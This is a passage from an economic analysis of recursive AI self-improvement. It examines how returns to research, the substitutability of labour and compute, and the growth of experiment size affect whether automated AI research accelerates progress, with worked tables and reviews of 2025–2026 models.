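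Davidson would object that more efficient algorithms also allow more experiments. But if we count effective compute, that input also grew faster in the past, at 2.4 a year instead of 1.3. Research effort would then have grown at about 1.9, and r would be 0.58. This figure needs no further reduction, but it is still below 1. When σ is 1, both ways of counting give the same answer about whether progress accelerates, if they are fitted to the same history.

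The result depends much more on how fast efficiency has grown, and *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* lists widely different estimates of that growth. The table keeps Ho and Whitfill's figures for everything else.

| Growth of efficiency a year | Basis | r with growing compute | r with fixed compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5× | Gundlach and colleagues, small training runs | 0.35 | 0.12 |
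| 3× | Pre-training, used by Ho and Whitfill | 0.96 | 0.32 |
| 10× | Ho's 2026 estimate for all methods | 2.0 | 0.67 |

With fixed compute, efficiency would have to grow more than thirtyfold a year for r to exceed 1. Ho's uncertainty range includes growth that fast, but his central estimate is far lower.

OpenAI also benefits from research done elsewhere. If academic labour and compute grew more slowly than OpenAI's, total research effort grew more slowly than Ho and Whitfill assumed, and r is higher than they estimated. When they measured effort by the number of published papers, their central estimates of r were above 1 for language models, computer vision and reinforcement learning. Each estimate fell below 1 when they reduced it to a third of its value.

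That cut assumes a σ of 1. If σ is 0.71, the value from American manufacturing, labour's contribution shrinks as labour becomes more abundant. With a hundred times the labour and the same chips, r would fall from 0.32 to about 0.07. If σ is above 1, labour's contribution grows, and r could eventually approach 0.96. Ho and Whitfill's calculation therefore still depends on σ, which could not be estimated precisely from the company data.

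### Estimates from 2026

Newer work hasn't produced a better estimate of σ. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, whose authors include Whitfill and Wu, calls their 2025 findings on substitution "inconclusive" and notes that researchers still don't know whether larger training runs require more experiment compute. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* cites Whitfill and Wu only for the possibility that experiment compute is a strong complement to labour, and leaves experiments out of its own model.

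A newer figure for r comes from *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which assumes that staff, experiment compute and efficiency all roughly triple each year. This makes r equal to 1 whatever the spending shares. But the calculation leaves out AI labour, which now matters more. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. If agents made up 5% of research spending and grew at that rate for a year, while efficiency still tripled, r would be about 0.73.

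Newer spending data give similar values for the other inputs. According to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*, Anthropic's compute spending is growing fourfold a year. OpenAI planned to triple its own in 2026. If chip prices are constant, these rates give an r between 0.9 and 1.1 in Ho and Whitfill's formula. Epoch AI's breakdown of Anthropic's roughly $9.7 billion in 2025 expenses also supports Ho and Whitfill's compute share. Even if everything not spent on compute went to research staff, R&D compute would have made up 59% of research spending.

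*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* also estimates how much more capable models help research, without first estimating σ. It measures capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. In its model, progress keeps accelerating without more compute or staff if each extra point on the index raises research effort by at least 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025. Anthropic's engineers reported that AI had made them about four times as productive. Spread over those 16 points, that would be a gain of 9% per point, which is below the 15% threshold and, according to the paper, probably still too high an estimate.

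If labour accounts for only a third of research effort and the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute (σ) is 1, the bottleneck widens the gap. A fourfold gain in labour productivity then raises research effort 1.6-fold, or about 3% per point.

Companies could provide better evidence by giving research teams random amounts of staff and compute and comparing their progress. The paper notes that this would be expensive and suggests a cheaper survey asking managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. Doubling is probably too small a change to reveal much about σ. With equal weights, doubling labour alone raises research effort 1.33-fold if σ is 0.5 and 1.46-fold if σ is 2, and few managers could judge the difference. Ten times the labour raises it 1.8-fold and 4.3-fold respectively, which is a large enough difference to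 notice, but managers would have to imagine a team unlike any they have run.

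## How reinvestment in scale changes the effective elasticity

Whitfill and Wu got opposite estimates of σ because useful experiments stay the same size in one version of their model and grow in proportion to the frontier run in the other. The actual growth rate may be in between, and a single extra exponent, m, can describe it.

### Experiments that grow part of the way

Suppose the number of useful experiments a company can run is

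useful experiments = A·K_res / (A·K_tra)^m

The numerator is the effective compute available for research, and the denominator is the effective compute that one useful experiment takes. Every quantity equals 1 at the start. The formula is only an illustration that puts Whitfill and Wu's two versions and Davidson's correction into the same notation. Nobody has fitted it to data.

If m is 0, the denominator stays at 1 and better algorithms multiply the number of experiments, as Davidson argued. If m is 1, A cancels and the number of experiments depends only on K_res/K_tra. If m is 0.5, experiments must be twice as large when the frontier run uses four times the effective compute.

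When physical compute is constant, the formula reduces to A^(1−m). A tenfold gain in efficiency then allows 10 times as many useful experiments if m is 0, 3.2 times as many if m is 0.5, and no more than before if m is 1. A higher m also reduces the number of extra experiments that new chips allow. A company that doubles both its research compute and its frontier run can do twice as many experiments if m is 0, but only 41% more if m is 0.5.

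Barnett's figures on past innovations give a rough estimate of m. If efficiency tripled each year, the effective compute used for a typical innovation grew 7.5-fold a year, while that used for frontier runs grew 12.6-fold. This implies an m of about 0.8 for the compute researchers used, though not necessarily for the compute they needed.

### One technology, three measured elasticities

Suppose labour rises 100-fold and algorithmic efficiency tenfold, while the company keeps the same chips. With equal weights and a ρ of −0.4, the pace of research is

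Y = [0.5·N^(−0.4) + 0.5·L^(−0.4)]^(−2.5)

where N is the number of useful experiments. Labour of 100 gives L^(−0.4) = 0.158, which contributes 0.079 to the sum in brackets. At an m of 1, N is still 1 and contributes 0.5. The sum is 0.579, and raising it to the power −2.5 gives a pace 3.9 times the original. The table repeats the calculation for smaller values of m.

| m | Useful experiments | Sum in brackets | Pace of research | Elasticity inferred from physical compute |
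|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.579 | 3.9× | 0.7 |
| 0.5 | 3.2 | 0.395 | 10× | 1.0 |
| 0 | 10 | 0.278 | 24× | 1.6 |

The last column is the effective elasticity, which an observer would infer without knowing that experiments had become cheaper. The observer sees 100 times the labour, the same chips and a faster pace, and looks for the ρ that satisfies

[0.5 + 0.5·100^ρ]^(1/ρ) = pace

Labour and useful experiments are complements in every row, with a σ of 0.71. The observer misses this because they attribute to labour the effect of each experiment needing less compute. A 24-fold speed-up requires a ρ of about 0.38, so the observer calculates an elasticity of 1/(1 − 0.38), or 1.6, and concludes that labour is a good substitute for compute.

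The inferred elasticity also depends on how much efficiency rose. The next table varies only that gain and gives the inferred elasticity in brackets.

| Gain in efficiency | m = 1 | m = 0.5 | m = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.9× (0.7) | 3.9× (0.7) | 3.9× (0.7) |
| 3-fold | 3.9× (0.7) | 6.2× (0.8) | 9.8× (1.0) |
| 10-fold | 3.9× (0.7) | 10× (1.0) | 24× (1.6) |
| 30-fold | 3.9× (0.7) | 16× (1.2) | 51× (infinite) |

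With a 30-fold gain and an m of 0, research goes about as fast as it would if labour and chips were perfect substitutes. No elasticity fits a larger gain.

The inferred elasticity also depends on how much labour grows. If labour rises 1,000-fold instead of 100-fold, and efficiency again rises tenfold, the elasticity at m = 0 falls from 1.6 to about 1.04. An effective elasticity therefore describes one period at one company, and an economist who measured 1.6 over two years couldn't use it to predict the next ten.

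AI may also raise efficiency quickly for a while and then stop. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, by Tom Cunningham and eight co-authors, calls this a growth spurt. In one of its examples, a task needs two processes that each use half of the compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Even cutting that process's compute to zero would only double overall efficiency. With this limit, research in the earlier example would go 7 times as fast at an m of 0, instead of 24 times, and the inferred elasticity would be 0.9.

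These speed-ups also don't account for ideas getting harder to find. If φ is 0.4 and there is no penalty for duplicated work (λ = 1), a tenfold gain in efficiency makes each further percentage gain about four times as hard. The speed-ups of 3.9, 10 and 24 then fall to 1.0, 2.6 and 6.1. If m is 1, the company would progress no faster than before, even with a hundred times as much labour.

### When progress accelerates without limit

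Suppose AI does all the research, using a fixed stock of chips. AI labour then grows in proportion to A, and the number of useful experiments grows in proportion to A^(1−m). As before, the growth rate of efficiency is proportional to A^(φ−1)·F^λ.

If labour and experiments are complements, the slower input eventually determines F. That is experiments whenever m is above 0, so F grows as A^(1−m) and the growth rate as A^(φ−1+λ(1−m)). Progress accelerates if this exponent is positive. Since r is λ/(1−φ), the condition is

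m < 1 − 1/r

If σ is 1 (the Cobb-Douglas case) and compute has a share of 0.67, then F grows as A^(0.67(1−m)+0.33), which is A^(1−0.67m). The condition becomes

r·(1 − 0.67m) > 1

If σ is above 1, labour can take over, and progress accelerates at any m as long as r exceeds 1.

| Returns to research (r) | Highest m with complements | Highest m if σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | none |
| 1.5 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
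| 2 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 1.0 |

An m of 0.8 would fail both tests at an r of 2. But if a company fails only narrowly, its progress slows gradually. Suppose φ is 0.6 and λ is 0.8, so that r is 2, and labour and experiments are complements. At an m of 0.4, each doubling of efficiency eventually raises the growth rate by 6%. At an m of 0.6, each doubling eventually lowers it by 5%, so even after a thousandfold gain in efficiency, the company would still be improving at more than half its initial rate. Whether progress accelerates forever is a separate question from whether it is fast for several years, which depends more on the size of the initial speed-up.

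### How recent models treat experiments

None of the main economic models from 2026 includes m. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* describes a core feedback loop in which better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI finds better algorithms. It measures the loop by multiplying three numbers:

1. the returns to research, r, which it puts at about 1;
2. the percentage by which research effort rises with each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index;
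3. the number of index points that come from a given gain in efficiency, which it puts at 6.5 for each unit on a natural-log scale, or about 4.5 points for each doubling.

Progress accelerates if the product exceeds 1. With an r of 1, each index point must add at least 1/6.5, or 15%, to research effort. The paper compares its estimate of 9% with this threshold.

The paper's model counts experiments as physical compute, so in the model a better algorithm doesn't directly give researchers more of them. But the paper calculates r from past growth rates, which already include any help researchers got from experiments that needed less compute. The calculation doesn't show how much of that help would continue if companies stopped buying chips.

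The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), a forecast of when AI will automate coding and research, also uses physical compute as the measure of experiment compute. It allocates fixed percentages of a company's compute to training, experiments and automated coders, and treats coding labour and experiment compute as slight complements, with a ρ of about −0.16. A company in this model can always run the same number of near-frontier experiments, because experiment compute (K_res) and training compute (K_tra) grow together.

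However, progress in the model can also get around the bottleneck through improvements in research taste, the skill of choosing what to test. The model multiplies the output of experiments by taste, which improves as AI becomes more capable, so a shortage of chips doesn't cap the effect of better taste. With the parameters chosen by Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, improving taste is enough to make progress accelerate in 38% of simulations. A high m is therefore less of an obstacle if AI can keep getting better at choosing experiments.

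*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* distinguishes the amount of research work each chip supplies from the share of tasks that AI can do at all. It treats tasks as complements, so those that only humans can do limit how much the others can contribute. The paper leaves out experiments, but an experiment whose compute needs never fell would limit research in much the same way.

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models an economy in which AI raises output, which pays for further research. In a simple simulation, fully automating software research and automating 5% of research in other sectors produces explosive growth within six years. They find that this result holds despite bottlenecks if the automation of tasks advances fast enough. A growing economy also lets AI companies buy more chips, but m limits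 how much those chips help. At an m of 1, a company that spends the extra money on larger frontier runs and on research in equal proportion can run no more useful experiments than before. It still gets a more capable model, which may make its AI researchers better.

### What m does to past estimates

One might try to correct the Cunningham model by letting efficiency multiply experiments and changing nothing else. With an m of 0 and a compute share of 0.67, a 1% gain in efficiency adds 0.67% to research effort solely because each experiment needs less compute. More capable AI would then have to supply only the remaining third, which would lower the threshold from 15% to 5% per index point.

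That would count the savings twice, because an r of 1 already includes them. If useful experiments are the right input, they must also replace physical compute in the estimate of r. In the past, they grew at the rate

growth of useful experiments = (1 − m)·g_A + g_res − m·g_tra

where g_A, g_res and g_tra are the yearly growth rates of efficiency, research compute and the frontier run, on a logarithmic scale. The table keeps the paper's threefold growth in efficiency, staff and experiment compute, and uses a compute share of 0.67. For training runs it uses 4.5-fold growth, the middle of the range the paper cites. Progress on fixed chips accelerates if the figure in either of the last two columns is above 1.

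| m | Useful experiments, yearly growth | r | If σ = 1: r(1 − 0.67m) | With complements: r(1 − m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9× | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 0.5 | 2.4× | 1.1 | 0.76 | 0.57 |
| 0.8 | 1.1× | 2.5 | 1.2 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.67× | 12 | 4.0 | 0 |

If σ is 1, a higher m makes acceleration more likely, which is the opposite of what the thresholds suggest. The thresholds treat r as fixed, while the table infers it from the historical record. If useful experiments have to grow with the frontier run, companies had fewer of them each year, yet efficiency still tripled. The small increase in total research effort must therefore have been very productive. A company that stopped enlarging its runs and added a huge AI workforce would get a lot from the extra effort.

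If labour and experiments are complements, there is no extra research effort, because experiments limit what the workforce can do. Whether labour can replace experiments makes no difference when m is 0, since both become abundant at the same rate, but it determines whether progress accelerates or stalls when m is 1. So the elasticity of substitution matters most if the sceptics are right about the size of experiments.

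When m is high, small changes in the inputs change the estimates a lot. At an m of 1, research effort hardly grew, so calculating r means dividing by a number close to zero. If training runs grew fourfold a year instead of 4.5-fold, r would be about 6, and if they grew fivefold, it would be about 54. The record may also overstate how fast researchers made discoveries. If efficiency at a fixed scale grew only 1.5-fold a year, as Gundlach and colleagues' small-scale estimate suggests, the figure for an m of 0.8 and a σ of 1 drops from 1.2 to 0.54.

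The paper's 15% threshold also depends on m. With a σ of 1, it stays at 15% if m is 0, because experiments that need less compute strengthen the feedback loop but also lower the estimate of r, and the two effects cancel exactly. The threshold falls to 8% at an m of 0.5, 4% at 0.8 and 1.3% at 1. If labour makes up a third of research effort, the productivity gain that Anthropic's engineers reported adds only about 3% per point, which is below the 4% threshold at an m of 0.8 but well above the 1.3% threshold at 1. The finding that progress isn't yet accelerating on its own therefore depends partly on m, which nobody has measured well.

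In a note for METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI systems, two of the paper's authors call the calibration "very loose and meant to be a first draft". They list experiments among several possible bottlenecks but don't find the evidence for any of them overwhelming, and they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

### Whether AI researchers would choose smaller tests

The record comes from companies where human researchers were expensive. Automation changes the cost of learning from small experiments. Suppose a company can test an idea with one large run, which takes 100 units of compute and an hour of analysis, or with a series of small runs, which together take 10 units and 50 hours of careful extrapolation. If compute costs $10 a unit and a researcher costs $100 an hour, the large run costs $1,100 and the small runs cost $5,100. If an AI does the same analysis for $1 an hour,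 those costs fall to $1,001 and $150.

Switching to the method that uses less compute would give the company a one-time tenfold increase in the number of tests it can run on the same chips. m falls only if AI researchers keep getting better at extrapolating as the frontier moves away from their tests. If each tenfold gain in efficiency also lets them halve the size of their tests relative to the frontier run, an m of 1 falls to 0.7. With an r of 2, that is low enough for progress to accelerate if σ is 1, but not if labour and experiments are complements.

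*TasteVal* (2026), a benchmark for research taste, could help measure this. An AI model proposes experiments and interprets the results, and the same coding agent carries them all out, so differences in coding skill don't affect the score. The benchmark compares how much compute the model and human experts need to reach a given result. If the experts need 20 GPU-hours and the model needs 10, the model has a compute multiplier of 2. A multiplier that is the same for small and large problems would work like the one-off switch above. To be evidence that m was falling, the multiplier would have to grow as researchers aimed at larger models.

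The gains from looking for different algorithms may be limited by training compute. In an appendix, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* gives an extreme model in which capability equals min(A, T)·T, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. Better algorithms help only until A reaches T. If T is 10, capability cannot exceed 100, however good the algorithms become. If AI development were like this, a company that froze its training compute would soon stop making progress, even with unlimited experiments.

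But the paper also suggests that because companies were scaling up, they found methods that work best at large scale. They had little reason to look for methods that make better use of small runs. Academic laboratories, which have fewer chips, already do some of this. An AI research workforce that couldn't get more chips would have a strong reason to do the same, and methods designed for small runs also take little compute to test.

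Davidson makes a similar argument about ρ in the Forethought essay. Economists tend to find that labour replaces capital more easily in the long run than in the short run. One explanation, from the economist Chad Jones, is that people need time to invent production methods that suit the new mix of inputs. Factories may take decades to reorganise, but Davidson thinks fast AI researchers could adapt in days or weeks. If so, both m and ρ could change soon after automation. He also cites a thought experiment in which unlimited AI researchers do a neural network's calculations in their heads and need no separate compute for experiments. He acknowledges that this wouldn't be feasible. Doing the calculations this way would also take far more compute than running the network directly.

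### AI researchers use chips too

AI labour takes up some of the compute that experiments need. An OpenAI chart reproduced in Willison (2026) shows that the median OpenAI researcher's daily spending on coding agents rose from almost nothing in February 2026 to about $150 in June and roughly $600 by late August. At the August rate, 250 working days would cost about $150,000 per researcher.

If a company uses half of its experiment chips to run AI researchers, the speed-ups in the worked example fall from 3.9, 10 and 24 to 2.1, 5.8 and 15. The company loses the largest share of its speed-up when m is 1, where experiments are already scarcest. It would do better to run fewer AI researchers and return some chips to experiments, so a high m also limits how much AI labour is worth having.

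Current AI agents may not be good enough at research for compute to be their main constraint. In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026), OpenAI's Codex agent reran eight research tasks on H100 chips instead of slower A6000s, with three runs per task. An automated reviewer's average score for the resulting papers fell slightly, from 4.51 to 4.26. The study attributes this to the agent's poor experiment design. The result is weak evidence about what better agents could do with more compute, because the test was small and the study found that automated reviewers are too generous to papers written by AI.

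*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* reports similar results from METR on speeding up the training of a small language model. AI agents found the first improvements cheaply, but their progress roughly stopped after a few thousand dollars of inference and experiments per run. Human contributors kept finding improvements, at an estimated $2,500 of labour for each 1% gain in speed. In this case, more compute helped the agents little because they ran out of good ideas.

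### Racing and waiting

A company's choices can have the same effect as a change in m. The formula depends on the effective compute of the frontier run, A·K_tra, and the company decides how fast that grows. If it uses only half of each efficiency gain, on a logarithmic scale, to make the frontier model more capable, an m of 0.8 is equivalent to 0.4. When r is 2, 0.4 is below the threshold even for complements. If the company keeps the frontier run's effective compute constant, m has no effect.

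A company in a close race may do the opposite. Suppose efficiency rises tenfold and the company also moves chips from serving customers to its frontier run, so that the run's effective compute rises 32-fold. An m of 0.8 then acts like an m of 1.2, and the number of useful experiments the company can run falls by 37%. Its AI researchers might see that smaller frontier runs would speed up research, but the people competing for customers may not want to wait. An outside observer who saw experiments grow with the frontier couldn't tell whether scientific need or competition was the cause.

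Even a company with an m of 0 would have to wait for results. *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026) points out that a training run consists partly of calculations that must be done in sequence. More chips allow more runs at the same time but can't shorten each run indefinitely. AI researchers also have to divide up the work, avoid duplicating it and learn from each other's results. If a company can run 10,000 experiments but can plan only 1,000 useful ones before seeing any results, the other 9,000 add little.

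Most growth models penalize duplicated work but still assume that enough researchers could make progress arbitrarily fast. Trammell instead sets a ceiling on how much research effort a company can use at once, which rises as the company gets better at coordinating its work. If the ceiling rises more slowly than the supply of AI researchers but faster than technology advances, progress still accelerates, but later. If the ceiling rises more slowly than technology advances, automation may speed up progress without making it accelerate indefinitely. Nobody has measured how quickly this ceiling rises in AI research. Small experiments should ease the limit, since they usually finish sooner and researchers can act on the results before planning the next round.
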